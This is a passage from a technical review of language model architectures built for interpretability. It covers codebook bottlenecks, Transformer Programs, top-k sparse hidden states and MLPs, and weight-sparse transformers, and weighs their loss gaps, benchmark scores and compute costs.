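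In the strictest model, with one code per head and per MLP, many codes matched states of the machine. In the last three MLP layers, Tamkin and colleagues found codes that activated on the second digit of one particular state, such as the 0 in 40. Others responded to one of the 686 possible combinations of a state and the digit after it. Each layer's output had only 128 dimensions, too few for each of these features to have its own neuron. The codes detected states with an average precision of 97.1 per cent, compared with 70.5 per cent for the best single neurons at the same recall.

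The researchers then tested whether the codes controlled the model's predictions. At a given point in a sequence, they replaced the active MLP codes with those for a different state, and the predictions shifted almost entirely to the new state's successors. Replacing the code in a single MLP layer, or in all the attention heads, had a much weaker effect, so the model evidently stored the state in several MLP layers.

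The match was imperfect because, in later layers, several states often shared a code, especially if similar digits tended to follow them. The last MLP used only 247 of its 10,000 codes, far fewer than the 686 combinations of state and digit. This sharing may explain some of the invalid transitions, since a model that confuses two states with overlapping successors will sometimes pick a successor of the wrong one. If so, the codes were tidy partly because they omitted distinctions needed to predict valid transitions.

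In the 410M language model, some codes responded to topics. Forcing the football codes to be active raised the share of generated passages that mentioned football from 7.5 to 95 per cent. The experiment shows that some codes can be used to steer the model's behaviour. Because Tamkin and colleagues picked these codes by hand from the attention heads, it does not show how many codes have a clear meaning or what the unconstrained MLPs were doing.

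### Transformer Programs

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, designed a transformer in which every step is simple enough to write as code. They built on RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Other researchers had already written a compiler, Tracr, that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Friedman and colleagues instead wanted to learn a program from training data.

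The first change in Transformer Programs is to the residual stream, which becomes a list of separate variables, each with its own dedicated positions. A categorical variable takes one of a fixed number of values, and a numerical variable holds a count. Each layer appends a new variable instead of adding to an existing one, which rules out superposition in the stream.

An attention head reads three variables, one each for its query, key and value. A learned table pairs each query value with a single key value. The head finds the nearest position whose key matches and copies its value, or copies the first token's value if nothing matches. A second type of head counts the matches. Each MLP reads two variables and acts as a lookup table with an output for every possible pair of inputs. Only the final classifier, which adds up scores for each possible answer, has ordinary continuous weights.

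One example is a two-layer program with one head per layer. Its input alternates letters and numbers and ends with a letter that appeared earlier. The program must output the number that followed that letter before, so the answer for a1b2b2a is 1. At each position, the first head copies the previous token. The second head then looks for a number whose copied token matches the current letter. The program got every test example right.

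None of these choices has a useful gradient, so training works with probabilities. For each choice, such as which variable a head should read, the model holds a score for every option. It adds random noise to the scores, divides them by a temperature and applies a softmax. This method is called Gumbel-softmax. At a temperature of 3, two options whose noisy scores differ by 1 get weights of 0.58 and 0.42, so both affect the result and get a gradient. At 0.01, one option gets practically all the weight. Friedman and colleagues lowered the temperature from 3 to 0.01 during training, then fixed the most probable option for each choice and converted the model to Python.

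### Accuracy against ordinary transformers

On seven small algorithmic tasks, with inputs of up to 8 or 16 tokens, the best Transformer Programs got more than 99 per cent of output tokens right on five. They scored 98.4 per cent on the double histogram, which involves counting the distinct tokens that occur equally often, and 75.7 per cent on ranking tokens by frequency. Ordinary transformers did better on most of the tasks. The exceptions involved counting, for which the programs have purpose-built heads. When Friedman and colleagues doubled both the vocabulary and the maximum length from 8 to 16, accuracy fell for both kinds of model, but much more for the programs, which were more than 50 percentage points behind in the hardest setting.

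The programs did surprisingly well on real text. In named entity recognition, where the model labels people, places and organisations in news sentences, their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 76.1, against 70.5 for the ordinary transformer. On four text classification tests, their accuracy ranged from 3 points below the ordinary transformer's to 0.7 points above it.

These comparisons are weak evidence about language modelling. All the models were small and trained from scratch on a labelled dataset, using ready-made word vectors. The named entity data had only about 14,000 training sentences, so a constraint might help by preventing overfitting. On three of the four classification tests, a method that only counts words came within about two points of the ordinary transformer, so these tasks need little computation and a bottleneck can't lose much accuracy on them.

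Friedman and colleagues blamed the failures mainly on training, and for one task they have good evidence that gradient descent failed to find a solution the architecture could express. A model with only two layers of one attention head each can reverse a sequence of up to 16 tokens by finding the length, subtracting the current position, and copying the token from the resulting position. From random starting weights, a two-layer model reached only about 24 per cent accuracy. When the researchers set the attention heads and the MLP's inputs to the correct values by hand and trained the rest, two runs out of three reached 99.9 per cent. For three of the four attention settings, leaving just that one random reduced accuracy to between 14 and 44 per cent.

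The restrictions on the modules probably reduce performance too. An attention table that pairs each query value with one key value can't easily express "less than", which human-written sorting programs use. Friedman and colleagues tried allowing several key values per query value and got similar accuracy, but the programs were harder to understand.

The Transformer Programs were already fairly hard to understand. The best programs for the seven tasks were 324 to 9,975 lines long, or 160 to 892 after automatic pruning. One sorting program had a head that attended to a 1 when filling early positions and a 4 when filling later ones, which is a rule of thumb rather than a sorting algorithm.

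### Correct tokens and correct answers

Later tests suggest that the original accuracy figures made Transformer Programs look better than they are. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) trained 2,160 of them on the same seven tasks and two kinds of addition. Earlier studies had counted correct tokens, and this one also counted how often the entire answer was right.

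| Task | Correct tokens | Correct whole answers |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100% | 100% |
| Sorting | 100% | 100% |
| Reversal | over 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Matching brackets, two types | 99.4% | 95.8% |
| Double histogram | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Frequency ranking | 82.9% | 16.5% |
| Addition | 75.1% | 2.7% |

These scores are for the best programs from the search, not averages. The program for addition gets three quarters of its tokens right but almost never gives the right sum. As with the finite-state machine, the average over tokens hid the failure. But ordinary transformers weren't scored in the same way, so we can't tell from the whole-answer figures how much of the failure is due to the bottleneck.

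Lee and colleagues found direct evidence that making the choices discrete reduces accuracy. Partway through one training run on addition, while the model could still blend options, it gave the right sum 90.5 per cent of the time, but the program extracted at that point was right only 14.2 per cent of the time. By the end of the run, when the choices had hardened, the model was right 56.1 per cent of the time. On the double histogram task, all five runs of an improved training recipe passed 99.89 per cent accuracy while they could still blend options, but only one finished with a perfect program.

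In return, researchers can check these models in a way that is impossible for an ordinary language model. One histogram program, which labels each token with the number of times it occurs, had a perfect test score but failed when the input was seven copies of the same token. Its code showed that it counted to seven correctly, but the classifier had no label for 7 because no training example had that answer. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and retrained five models. All five then gave the right answer on all 335,922 possible inputs in the range the researchers checked. They had less success with frequency ranking, where the programs exceeded 2,000 lines and the researchers could trace individual mistakes but not work out the whole algorithm.

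### Successors, and the question of scale

*Adaptive Transformer Programs* (Lai-Dang, Kang and Son, 2025) is the most direct successor to Transformer Programs. It changes how training moves from soft to hard choices, lets attention heads mix exact matches with graded scores, and adds position information to the counting heads. Accuracy rose from 66.8 to 91.8 per cent on the double histogram and from 76.4 to 80.8 per cent on frequency ranking. The programs were also shorter, in one case 827 lines instead of 5,520.

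The size of the improvement is doubtful. Friedman and colleagues had reported 98.4 per cent on the double histogram with the original method, higher than the new method's score. In the 2026 tests, whole-answer accuracy on that task ranged from 32 to 97.5 per cent between runs that differed only in their random starting weights. Lee and colleagues' own implementation of the adaptive version averaged 65 per cent token accuracy on frequency ranking, compared with 82 per cent for the original. Their implementation may have differed in ways that affected the result, but the adaptive version is evidently not a dependable fix.

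The Discrete Transformer, introduced by Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) in *Weights to Code*, uses single numbers as variables instead of categories. Attention heads only move numbers between positions, and tiny MLPs combine two numbers at a time. A search program then finds a formula for each MLP. For example, it recovered the exact formula for whether two bits differ, x + y − 2xy. The extracted code was fully accurate on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks. Zhang and colleagues compared the method with one for recurrent networks, not with a dense transformer, so the results don't show how much performance the design loses. They say that the design gives up expressive power, that some computations would need more layers as the input gets longer, and that larger models remain future work.

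For small algorithmic tasks, the constraint may not be necessary. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) describes a method for extracting simple programs from ordinary transformers, each trained on a single synthetic task. The method often works when the transformer also handles inputs longer than those it trained on. Whether language models contain similar programs is still unknown.

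*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) and *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) both use codebooks to analyse the activations of already trained models.

Nobody appears to have pretrained a large language model with either bottleneck. The closest model is ConceptLM, which Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) describe in *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*. They trained it from scratch with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and trained smaller versions on up to 300 billion tokens. ConceptLM averages the hidden states of every four tokens, learns codebooks for the averages and predicts the next average as a weighted blend of codes. It then adds that prediction to the ordinary hidden states, which remain continuous, so the codebook adds information without restricting what passes through the model. The researchers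 aimed to improve performance rather than transparency.

At 1.5 billion parameters, ConceptLM performed better than a dense model with extra layers to match its size. Its perplexity on web text was 14.40, against 14.94 for the dense model, a gain of about 0.04 nats. It is unclear how much the discrete codes contributed. A similar model without codebooks reached 14.60, and at 410 million parameters on another dataset, it did slightly better than ConceptLM, at 8.67 against 8.70.

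## Top-k activations: sparse hidden states and sparse MLP layers

A top-k activation makes a discrete choice, as a codebook does, but it chooses units instead of fixed vectors, and each selected unit can take any value. How much this hurts performance depends on where in the network it is applied. TopK Language Models apply it to the hidden state that each layer passes on, and their loss is 0.09 to 0.24 nats higher than the baseline's. The Sparse Transformer applies it only to the neurons inside each MLP, and needs eight times as many neurons as a dense model to reach the same loss. Some larger models with sparse MLPs come much closer to their baselines, but their designers mostly wanted speed and set looser limits on how many neurons can be active.

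### Top-k hidden states and their loss gaps

Takahashi and colleagues wanted a language model whose hidden units behave like the features of a sparse autoencoder, without fitting an autoencoder afterwards. They used the Llama architecture and applied a top-k function with k = 64 to the output of every layer except the last two.

The top-k models, with 8, 16 or 24 layers, were trained on about 20 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, as were dense baselines of the same width and depth. After the annealing phase, the top-k models trained for 16,000 steps at full sparsity.

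| Width | Layers | Dense perplexity | Top-k perplexity | Loss gap (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 8 | 14.67 | 16.13 | 0.09 |
| 1,024 | 16 | 12.67 | 15.25 | 0.19 |
| 1,024 | 24 | 11.76 | 14.96 | 0.24 |
| 2,048 | 8 | 11.22 | 12.32 | 0.09 |
| 2,048 | 16 | 9.89 | 11.77 | 0.17 |
| 2,048 | 24 | 9.33 | 11.63 | 0.22 |

The gap is slightly smaller in the wider models, which is encouraging because those models were also sparser. With k fixed at 64, only 3 per cent of their units were active, compared with 6 per cent in the narrow models.

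The effect of depth is less encouraging. Going from 8 to 24 layers lowers the narrow dense model's loss by 0.22 nats, but the narrow top-k model's by only 0.08. At both widths, the 24-layer top-k model still has a higher perplexity than the 8-layer dense one, despite using roughly 2.5 to 3 times as much arithmetic per token on the same number of tokens. Its compute multiplier must therefore be higher than that ratio.

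Part of this trend probably comes from the two dense layers at the end, which make up a quarter of an 8-layer model but only a twelfth of a 24-layer one. In the narrow 8-layer model, the gap was 0.28 nats with top-k in every layer, 0.15 with the last layer dense, and 0.09 with the last two dense. The model has to compute probabilities for all 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary from the last hidden state, which is presumably hard with 64 nonzero numbers.

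Training difficulties may explain some of the rest. Top-k blocks the gradient to every unit it switches off, and in a deep model this happens in layer after layer. In *Q-Sparse*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) applied top-k to the inputs of every linear layer in a transformer. Even when they kept half the entries, the gradients in the lowest layers were much smaller than in a dense model. The straight-through estimator, which also sends a gradient to the unselected entries, largely fixed the problem. Takahashi and colleagues don't describe a remedy like this, so their deeper models may have been harder to train than necessary.

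Raising k removed only a small part of the gap. In the narrow 8-layer model, lowering k to 8 raised the gap to 0.25 nats, but raising it to 512, half of all the units, only reduced the gap to 0.07, about four fifths of its size at k = 64. This suggests that something else in the design causes the remaining gap. It may be the activation function that these layers apply to their output along with top-k. If it is ReLU, it removes all the negative values that a normal layer would pass on. A model with this activation function but no top-k would separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't include one.

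### Lower test scores at the same loss

Takahashi and colleagues conclude that the constraint "does not materially degrade language-model performance", and say the test scores of their two largest models are only a few points apart. The table compares those two models and the narrow 24-layer dense model, whose perplexity is close to that of the wide top-k model. Scores are percentages.

| Test | Dense, width 2,048 | Top-k, width 2,048 | Dense, width 1,024 | Chance |
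|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation perplexity | 9.33 | 11.63 | 11.76 | – |
| ARC-Easy | 64.1 | 32.6 | 56.3 | about 25 |
| ARC-Challenge | 29.5 | 21.4 | 24.1 | about 25 |
| HellaSwag | 37.5 | 27.9 | 32.1 | 25 |
| OpenBookQA | 25.4 | 27.8 | 21.8 | 25 |
| Winogrande | 53.2 | 52.3 | 48.9 | 50 |
| LAMBADA | 38.8 | 35.1 | 31.6 | near 0 |

Results on the first three tests contradict the claim. The top-k model's accuracy falls by half on ARC-Easy. It drops by almost 10 points to near chance on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, and falls below chance on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions. The top-k model compares fairly well with the dense model on LAMBADA. It also scores about as well on OpenBookQA and Winogrande, but both models are so close to chance on those tests that this means little.

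The wide top-k model has about the same perplexity as the narrow dense one, so widening the hidden state can offset the effect of sparsity on loss. The researchers call this a moderate increase in model size, but doubling the width quadruples the number of weights in the attention matrices and at least doubles the number in the MLPs.

The two models have quite different abilities at the same loss. The narrow dense model is 24 points better on ARC-Easy and 4 points better on HellaSwag, while the wide top-k model is better on LAMBADA. The smallest dense model, with 8 layers and a perplexity of 14.67, scores 50 per cent on ARC-Easy, whereas the best of the six top-k models scores 35.5 per cent. Judging the top-k models by their loss would therefore greatly underestimate the damage to their ARC-Easy performance.

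One possible reason is that top-k models perform badly on text unlike their training data. On Wikipedia text, the narrow models' gaps were 1.22 nats at 8 layers, 0.88 at 16 and 0.48 at 24. These gaps are far larger than those on held-out FineWeb-Edu text, and they shrink with depth instead of growing. Raising k from 64 to 512 in the 8-layer model cut the Wikipedia gap from 1.22 to 0.14 nats, so the tight limit hurt performance a lot on this text. But the figures are noisy, since the model with k = 16 did worse than the one with k = 8.

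In a follow-up from March 2026, Takahashi and colleagues widened the top-k models to 3,072 and compared them with dense models of width 1,024. At 24 layers, the top-k model had the lower loss, 2.25 nats against 2.47. The comparison favours the top-k model, as the first paper's dense model of width 2,048 had already reached 2.23. On HellaSwag the top-k model was now less than a point behind, but on ARC-Easy, a test of school science, it scored 47.1 per cent against the dense model's 57.4, despite its lower loss. The new scores may not be comparable with the old ones, because the baseline's scores changed too.

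In exchange, the units became more selective. Takahashi and colleagues measured the entropy of each unit's activity over the vocabulary, which is higher when the activity is spread more evenly. Entropy was 6 to 7 throughout the top-k layers, compared with about 9.4 in the early layers of the dense model and 8 to 9 near its output. Part of this drop is automatic, because a unit that is usually off has fewer tokens to spread its activity over.

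A more distinctive advantage is that each unit keeps its position across layers and training checkpoints, so researchers can track it. During training, unit 894 came to respond to the word "work", at first only in the lower layers and later in nearly all of them. When the researchers increased its activation in layer 22, the model generated text about machines and power plants, but soon became repetitive.

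### The Sparse Transformer: top-k inside the MLP

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, put the top-k function inside the MLP and left the hidden state alone. They meant the model as a testbed for interpretability methods, and also trained a dense MLP to imitate one of its sparse ones. Each MLP computes

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

The matrix V_in produces the inputs to the neurons, and each column of V_out is the vector that one neuron adds to the residual stream when it is active. With K = 8, the MLP's output is a weighted sum of at most eight of these vectors. This limit does not apply to the attention heads or the residual stream.

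The models have five layers and a width of 256, and each MLP has 256 × M neurons. The researchers trained one model for every combination of seven values of M, from 1 to 64, and five settings of K (8, 16, 32, 64 and no limit). They trained all 35 models on the same 4.9 billion tokens of TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories, in the same order.

Korznikov and colleagues then fitted a formula to the 35 validation losses:

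L(M, K) = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

Both exponents are small, so large changes in M or K have modest effects. Doubling the width lowers the predicted loss by 2.6 per cent, and doubling the number of active neurons lowers it by 1 per cent.

For M = 32 and K = 8, the configuration the researchers used in the rest of the paper, the two factors are 0.877 and 0.969. The predicted loss is therefore 1.696 × 0.877 × 0.969, or 1.441 nats. The actual loss was 1.466 nats, so the prediction was 0.025 nats too low for the one sparse model they studied closely. That error is more than half the size of the 0.044-nat effect that the formula predicts for lowering K from 64 to 8 at this width.

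### How much extra width the sparsity requires

Under the formula, if K falls from 64 to 8, M must grow by a factor of 8^(0.015/0.038), or about 2.3, to keep the loss the same. Korznikov and colleagues infer that a moderate increase in width can offset strong sparsity, and see this as a route to larger interpretable models. Given their confidence intervals for the two exponents, the factor could be anywhere from about 1.9 to 3.

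But this applies to making a sparse model sparser. The dense model that matches the loss of the paper's chosen sparse model has M = 4, or 1,024 neurons per layer. The sparse model has eight active neurons per layer out of 8,192, so it is eight times as wide. The formula gives a similar increase, 6.8 times, if all 1,024 neurons of the dense model are treated as active, so that K falls by a factor of 128.

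Compute increases somewhat less than eightfold because the attention layers stay the same size. Excluding the embeddings and the output layer, each layer of the sparse model has about 5.7 times as many weights as a layer of the dense one. Software could skip the columns of V_out that belong to inactive neurons, but it would still have to compute all 8,192 inputs to find the eight largest, so a forward pass would take about three times as much arithmetic as in the dense model.

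Widening the MLP also helps less at the sparse end of the grid, because many neurons stop activating. Every 1,000 steps, the researchers reset any neuron that had almost stopped activating, but 3.5 per cent of the neurons in the chosen model were still dead at the end of training. At M = 64 and K = 8, 22.9 per cent were dead, so they chose M = 32. Widening the MLP further to make up for sparsity would probably require a better way to keep neurons active.

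Extrapolation is also risky because the formula has no irreducible loss. It predicts that a wide enough MLP could bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, although nobody can predict every next word of a story and a five-layer model has its own limits. This matters little within the range of the grid, but the most important question for larger models is whether sparse and dense models approach the same minimum loss, and the formula can't answer it. If they do, extra width can always make up for sparsity, but if the minimum is higher for sparse models, no amount of width will let them match a dense model whose loss is already below it.

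Wang and colleagues did include a floor when they fitted the losses of Q-Sparse models with 300 million to 7 billion parameters. Their formula is

L = 1.86 + A(S) / N^0.10

where N is the number of parameters and A(S) rises with S, the share of activations set to zero. According to this formula, the gap between sparse and dense models shrinks as both get larger, though it takes about a thousand times as many parameters to halve it. They conclude that a large enough sparse model can eventually match a dense one of the same size. But they gave sparse and dense models the same floor and the same exponent, so any fit of this form leads to that conclusion. They also found that models with 40 per cent of activations set to zero already matched their baselines, which is a far milder constraint than the Sparse Transformer's, where 99.9 per cent of the MLP neurons are off.

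### Whether the neurons became easier to understand

Korznikov and colleagues measured interpretability with an automated test called AutoInterp. For each of 100 randomly chosen neurons, a language model reads the passages that activate the neuron most strongly and writes a description of what they have in common. It then uses only this description to sort 20 new passages into those that activate the neuron and those that don't. Half of the new passages activate it, so guessing would score 0.5.

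| Model | AutoInterp score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, M = 4 (same loss as the sparse model) | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, M = 32 (same width) | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse, M = 32, K = 8 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The sparse model's lead is large, and the dense model of the same width shows that width alone can explain only a small part of it. However, tests of this kind can be easy to pass. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders whose feature directions had to stay close to random starting values. These scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for normally trained ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that autoencoders can get similar scores on trained transformers and on transformers with random weights.

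A high score therefore means that a short description predicts when a unit is active, which may reflect the text as much as anything the network has learned. This is less of a problem for the Sparse Transformer than for an autoencoder, because the Sparse Transformer's neurons are the units the model computes with. The dense models also scored much lower on the same test. A sparse model with random, frozen input weights would be a useful further control, since it would show how much of the 0.866 comes from training.

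Softmax linear units had scored well on strong activations, but other features were hidden in their weak ones. A top-k gate makes this harder by setting most activations to exactly zero, though the eight that remain can still vary in strength. The test samples active passages in proportion to their activation strength, so it gives more weight to strong activations. The paper's examples suggest that weak activations are less selective. One neuron responds to the colon or dash just before a story reveals something surprising, but at about a tenth of its peak strength it also responds to ordinary words such as "it", "that" and "in".

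The circuits in the sparse model are small. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98 per cent. With only 11 of its 40,960 MLP neurons left on, the model keeps 96 per cent of that probability. The researchers tested 16 such prompts and found a circuit that kept at least 95 per cent of the probability for 15 of them. The median circuit size was 12 neurons.

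It is easy to read too much into these results, because the researchers chose prompts with a very predictable next word and gave no comparable figures for a dense model. A small circuit can also be sufficient for a prediction without being necessary. For a sentence about a girl who brushes her hair and looks in the "mirror", three neurons were enough to reproduce the prediction, but switching them off left 90 per cent of the probability in place. Other neurons evidently support the same prediction, so studying only the circuit would miss much of what the model does.

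### Sparse MLPs in larger models

Engineers also use sparse MLPs to make models faster, and their results are much better than those above. *Spark Transformer* (You, Wu and colleagues, 2025) retrained Gemma-2 2B, Google's 2-billion-parameter model, on the original 2 trillion tokens with a top-k MLP and a limit on how many tokens each position can attend to. Only 8 per cent of the MLP neurons are active for each token, yet the model nearly matched the original on standard benchmarks. It has the same number of parameters and uses 40 per cent of the arithmetic per token.

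The design details made a large difference. In shorter runs at the same 8 per cent, simply adding top-k to Gemma's own MLP led to a much higher training loss. The successful version uses just under half of the input's dimensions to decide which neurons are active, and the rest to help set their strength. You et al. introduced this split to save computation and were surprised that it also improved quality. If a change like this can remove most of the penalty, some of the loss gap in other top-k models may also come from their design rather than from sparsity itself.

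They also had to replace the top-k operation, because the standard version for their hardware slowed training more than tenfold. Instead, they estimated the cut-off from the mean and standard deviation of the neurons' inputs. If the inputs follow a normal distribution, a cut-off 1.4 standard deviations above the mean keeps about 8 per cent of them.

Eight per cent still amounts to 1,106 active neurons in every layer, far too many for a person to examine. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) got the number much lower without top-k, by using ReLU and adding a small penalty on the total activation of the MLPs. The same kind of penalty eliminated superposition in toy models but raised their loss. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, an average of fewer than 30 of the 5,632 neurons in each layer were active, compared with 911 in the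 same model without the penalty. The loss rose by less than 2 per cent, and mean accuracy on seven tests fell from 46.4 to 46.2 per cent.

A 2 per cent rise in loss can still correspond to a compute multiplier of about 1.2, based on the conversion for repeated training data described earlier. But with software designed for sparse MLPs, this model trained 12 per cent faster than the baseline, which would offset part of that. The average number of active neurons fell from 39 at 0.5 billion parameters to 24 at 2 billion, with almost no change in accuracy at any size.

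One advantage of the penalty over top-k is that it lets the number of active neurons vary between tokens. In the model of Cetin and colleagues, the tokens with the most active neurons often had more than ten times the average number. Activity was highest at the start of a text, where there is little context, and lowest on predictable fragments such as parts of web addresses. Top-k's fixed number of active neurons might contribute to the weak results of the top-k language models on short science questions, although it wouldn't explain their high loss on Wikipedia articles.

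These results don't show how much performance a readable model loses, because neither team tested whether people could understand the neurons. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) did aim for interpretability at a similar scale in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*. Their ParityTransformer replaces the input to every MLP with a weighted sum of a few directions from a very long list. A learned list would take too much memory, so the model computes each direction from its index number by a fixed rule. It also organises the directions into a hierarchy, so it can search for the best ones without scoring them all.

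Mack and colleagues trained these models on 20 billion tokens, then trained dense models until they reached almost the same loss. At 1.3 billion parameters, the dense model needed only 3 billion tokens. The constrained model scored slightly higher on HellaSwag (38.5 per cent against 37.0) and LAMBADA (31.1 against 29.3). So unlike the top-k language models, it performed about as well as a dense model with similar loss, at least on these two tests. A version with an additional training objective, meant to make the features more selective, scored only 26.4 per cent on LAMBADA.

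The difference in tokens alone implies a compute multiplier of 6.7. Mack and colleagues put the full multiplier at 8 to 14 for the larger model, presumably because the bottleneck also adds work for every token. They consider this a practical middle ground between analysing an ordinary model after training and training one with sparse weights.

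## Weight-sparse transformers

Each active neuron in a top-k MLP still reads from every channel of the residual stream, even when only eight neurons are active. Weight-sparse transformers remove most of these connections. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on Python code, keeping as few as one weight in a thousand nonzero. This made circuits about 16 times smaller at the same loss, but the models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as comparable dense models. Some of the extra compute is due to imperfect training methods, and some to chips built to multiply dense matrices.

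### Keeping one weight in a thousand

Most of the models have eight layers, a width of 2,048 and an architecture close to GPT-2's. After each update, the training code sets all but the largest-magnitude entries of each weight matrix to zero, leaving every matrix with the same share of nonzero weights. If that share is 1 per cent, a neuron receives input from about 20 channels on average instead of 2,048.

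A weight can become nonzero again after the software sets it to zero, but only through a large change in a single step. Suppose a matrix has four entries and may keep two nonzero. If an update leaves them at 0.50, −0.30, 0.04 and −0.02, the software sets the last two to zero. To replace the second entry, the third would have to move from 0 to beyond 0.30 in one step. Ten steps of 0.04 in the same direction wouldn't be enough, because the software resets the entry to zero after each one.

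Training therefore starts with a dense model. The share of nonzero weights falls linearly over the first half of training, or the first 80 per cent for the largest and sparsest models. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, includes a factor of 1/√L₀, where L₀ is the number of nonzero weights. This factor is about 32 times larger when one weight in a thousand is nonzero than when the model is dense. Without this factor, reducing the number of nonzero weights gradually brought no benefit. Gao and colleagues also tried penalising a smooth estimate of L₀ instead of ranking the weights, but the loss was slightly higher at every level of sparsity.

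The activations are only mildly sparse. Wherever a layer reads from the residual stream, computes or writes back, the model keeps the quarter of the values with the largest magnitudes and sets the rest to zero. It normalises with RMSNorm, which rescales a vector without subtracting its mean, so zeros stay zero. In the softmax linear unit models, LayerNorm turned them into negative numbers.

The model has one dense part, a table with an entry for every pair of tokens, which adds a prediction based only on the most recent token. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. Gao and colleagues included it because it is simple to interpret, lowers the loss and means the sparse weights don't have to encode which tokens often follow each other. But the models' losses are therefore slightly lower than they would be with sparse weights alone.

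### Finding the smallest circuit for a task

To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of Python code. In one, it closes a string with a single or double quotation mark to match the opening one. In another, it must remember whether a variable holds a set or a string to choose between ".add" and "+=".

The researchers then looked for the smallest circuit, or part of the model, that could do each task. A circuit is made of nodes and edges. A node is a small unit such as a single neuron, an attention channel, or a channel that a layer reads from or writes to, and an edge is a nonzero weight connecting two nodes. The researchers trained a score for each node, kept the nodes with positive scores, and froze every other node's activation at its average over the training data. They left the model's own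 weights unchanged.

The scores are trained to minimise the task loss plus a penalty for every node kept. Since keeping or removing a node is a discrete choice, the gradient comes from a smooth substitute, much as in the straight-through estimator. Finally, the software adjusts the number of nodes until the circuit just reaches a target loss, usually 0.15 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer. The circuit must use the same nodes for every prompt and token position. Results depended heavily on the settings of this procedure, so the researchers ran the pruning 256 times for each combination of model and task.

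The 16-fold reduction is in edge count, averaged across tasks, and was similar at every target loss. Removing the circuits' nodes from the full models severely damaged performance on the tasks, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

Part of the reduction comes from counting edges. If a circuit contains ten input channels and ten neurons, a dense model has 100 edges between them, while a sparse model has only those that survived training. Counting nodes avoids this problem. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, counted nodes in a replication with two-layer models trained on simple English stories. On two of three tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model. On the third, only two of them did, and the reduction was smaller. The advantage is therefore real but less uniform than the 16-fold average suggests.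 Whether the circuits reflect what the full model does is a separate question.

### How much of the cost comes from learning

Gao and colleagues give a single range for the extra compute and don't divide it between causes. A simple calculation gives a similar range. Suppose each nonzero weight in a sparse model is about as useful as a weight in a dense model, and the hardware carries out every multiplication by zero. A model in which one weight in 100 to one in 1,000 is nonzero would then need 100 to 1,000 times as much arithmetic as an equally good dense model. For example, Drori's widest model has 0.9 million nonzero weights, or one in 500, so it has about 450 million weights in total. That is roughly 300 times the dense model's 1.4 million.

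A nonzero weight could be worth more than this because its position is learned, or less because the learned positions are poor. For example, the compute spent on the many dead neurons is wasted. To keep neurons alive, Gao and colleagues required each one to have at least four nonzero weights, but this raised the loss, and they aren't sure they would do it again. They hope that better ways of restarting dead neurons will help.

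They also believe their method explores too few of the possible arrangements of nonzero weights. This is probably partly because a zeroed weight has to make a large jump in a single step to become nonzero again, which favours weights that were already large when the model became sparse. Some other sparse training methods keep a full dense copy of the weights, which would let a zeroed weight build up over many steps before it returns.

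The training recipe is unfinished. The researchers found a bug that made the embeddings and biases go from dense to sparse within a few steps in the middle of training, but they left it in because fixing it made the models very slightly worse. Drori lowered the loss slightly by reducing the share of nonzero weights exponentially instead of linearly, and again by making the residual stream mildly sparse. Neither paper shows how far an improved recipe could reduce the 100-fold to 1,000-fold increase in compute.

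### Why scattered zeros save so little time

Dense matrix multiplication is fast because the chip works on large blocks. It copies a contiguous block of numbers into fast memory, and specialised circuits called Tensor Cores multiply whole blocks at once, using each number many times. On an Nvidia H100, the Tensor Cores carry out about 989 trillion operations per second at half precision. Its other arithmetic units, mainly the general-purpose CUDA cores, carry out about 60 trillion.

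Scattered zeros hardly ever fill a whole block. A block of 128 by 256 weights has 32,768 entries, so if one weight in a thousand is nonzero, the block contains about 33 nonzero weights. The Tensor Cores therefore have to process nearly every block, zeros included. Inactive neurons are easier to exploit because the chip can skip a whole row or column of weights for each one. Even then, Cetin and colleagues point out that doing less arithmetic often makes a model slower, and they had to design a new storage format to benefit from inactive neurons.

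Gao and colleagues tried several remedies:

- **CUDA cores.** These can skip individual zeros, but they run at about a sixteenth of the speed. Judging by speed alone, they should win when fewer than about 6 per cent of the weights are nonzero. In practice they won only below 1 per cent, presumably because fetching scattered weights causes further delays.
- **Partly regular sparsity.** Nvidia's chips have a faster mode for matrices in which at least two of every four neighbouring entries are zero. This can at most double the speed, and the actual gain was generally smaller.
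- **Faster selection.** Finding the largest entries took up a significant share of the time. A binary search for the cut-off value was much faster than the standard sorting method.

The inefficiency they call fundamental comes from multiplying by scattered weights. Any chip that does this needs wiring that can send any weight to any arithmetic unit, and the wiring takes up space that a dense design can use for more arithmetic. They conclude that weight-sparse models can never match dense ones in operations per second, even on hardware designed for sparsity. A sparse model could in principle make up for this by needing far fewer operations, but they doubt such models will ever be nearly as efficient as dense ones.

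Training has an additional problem. For each weight matrix, a training step involves three multiplications of about the same size:

| Multiplication | What it produces | Sparse weights involved? |
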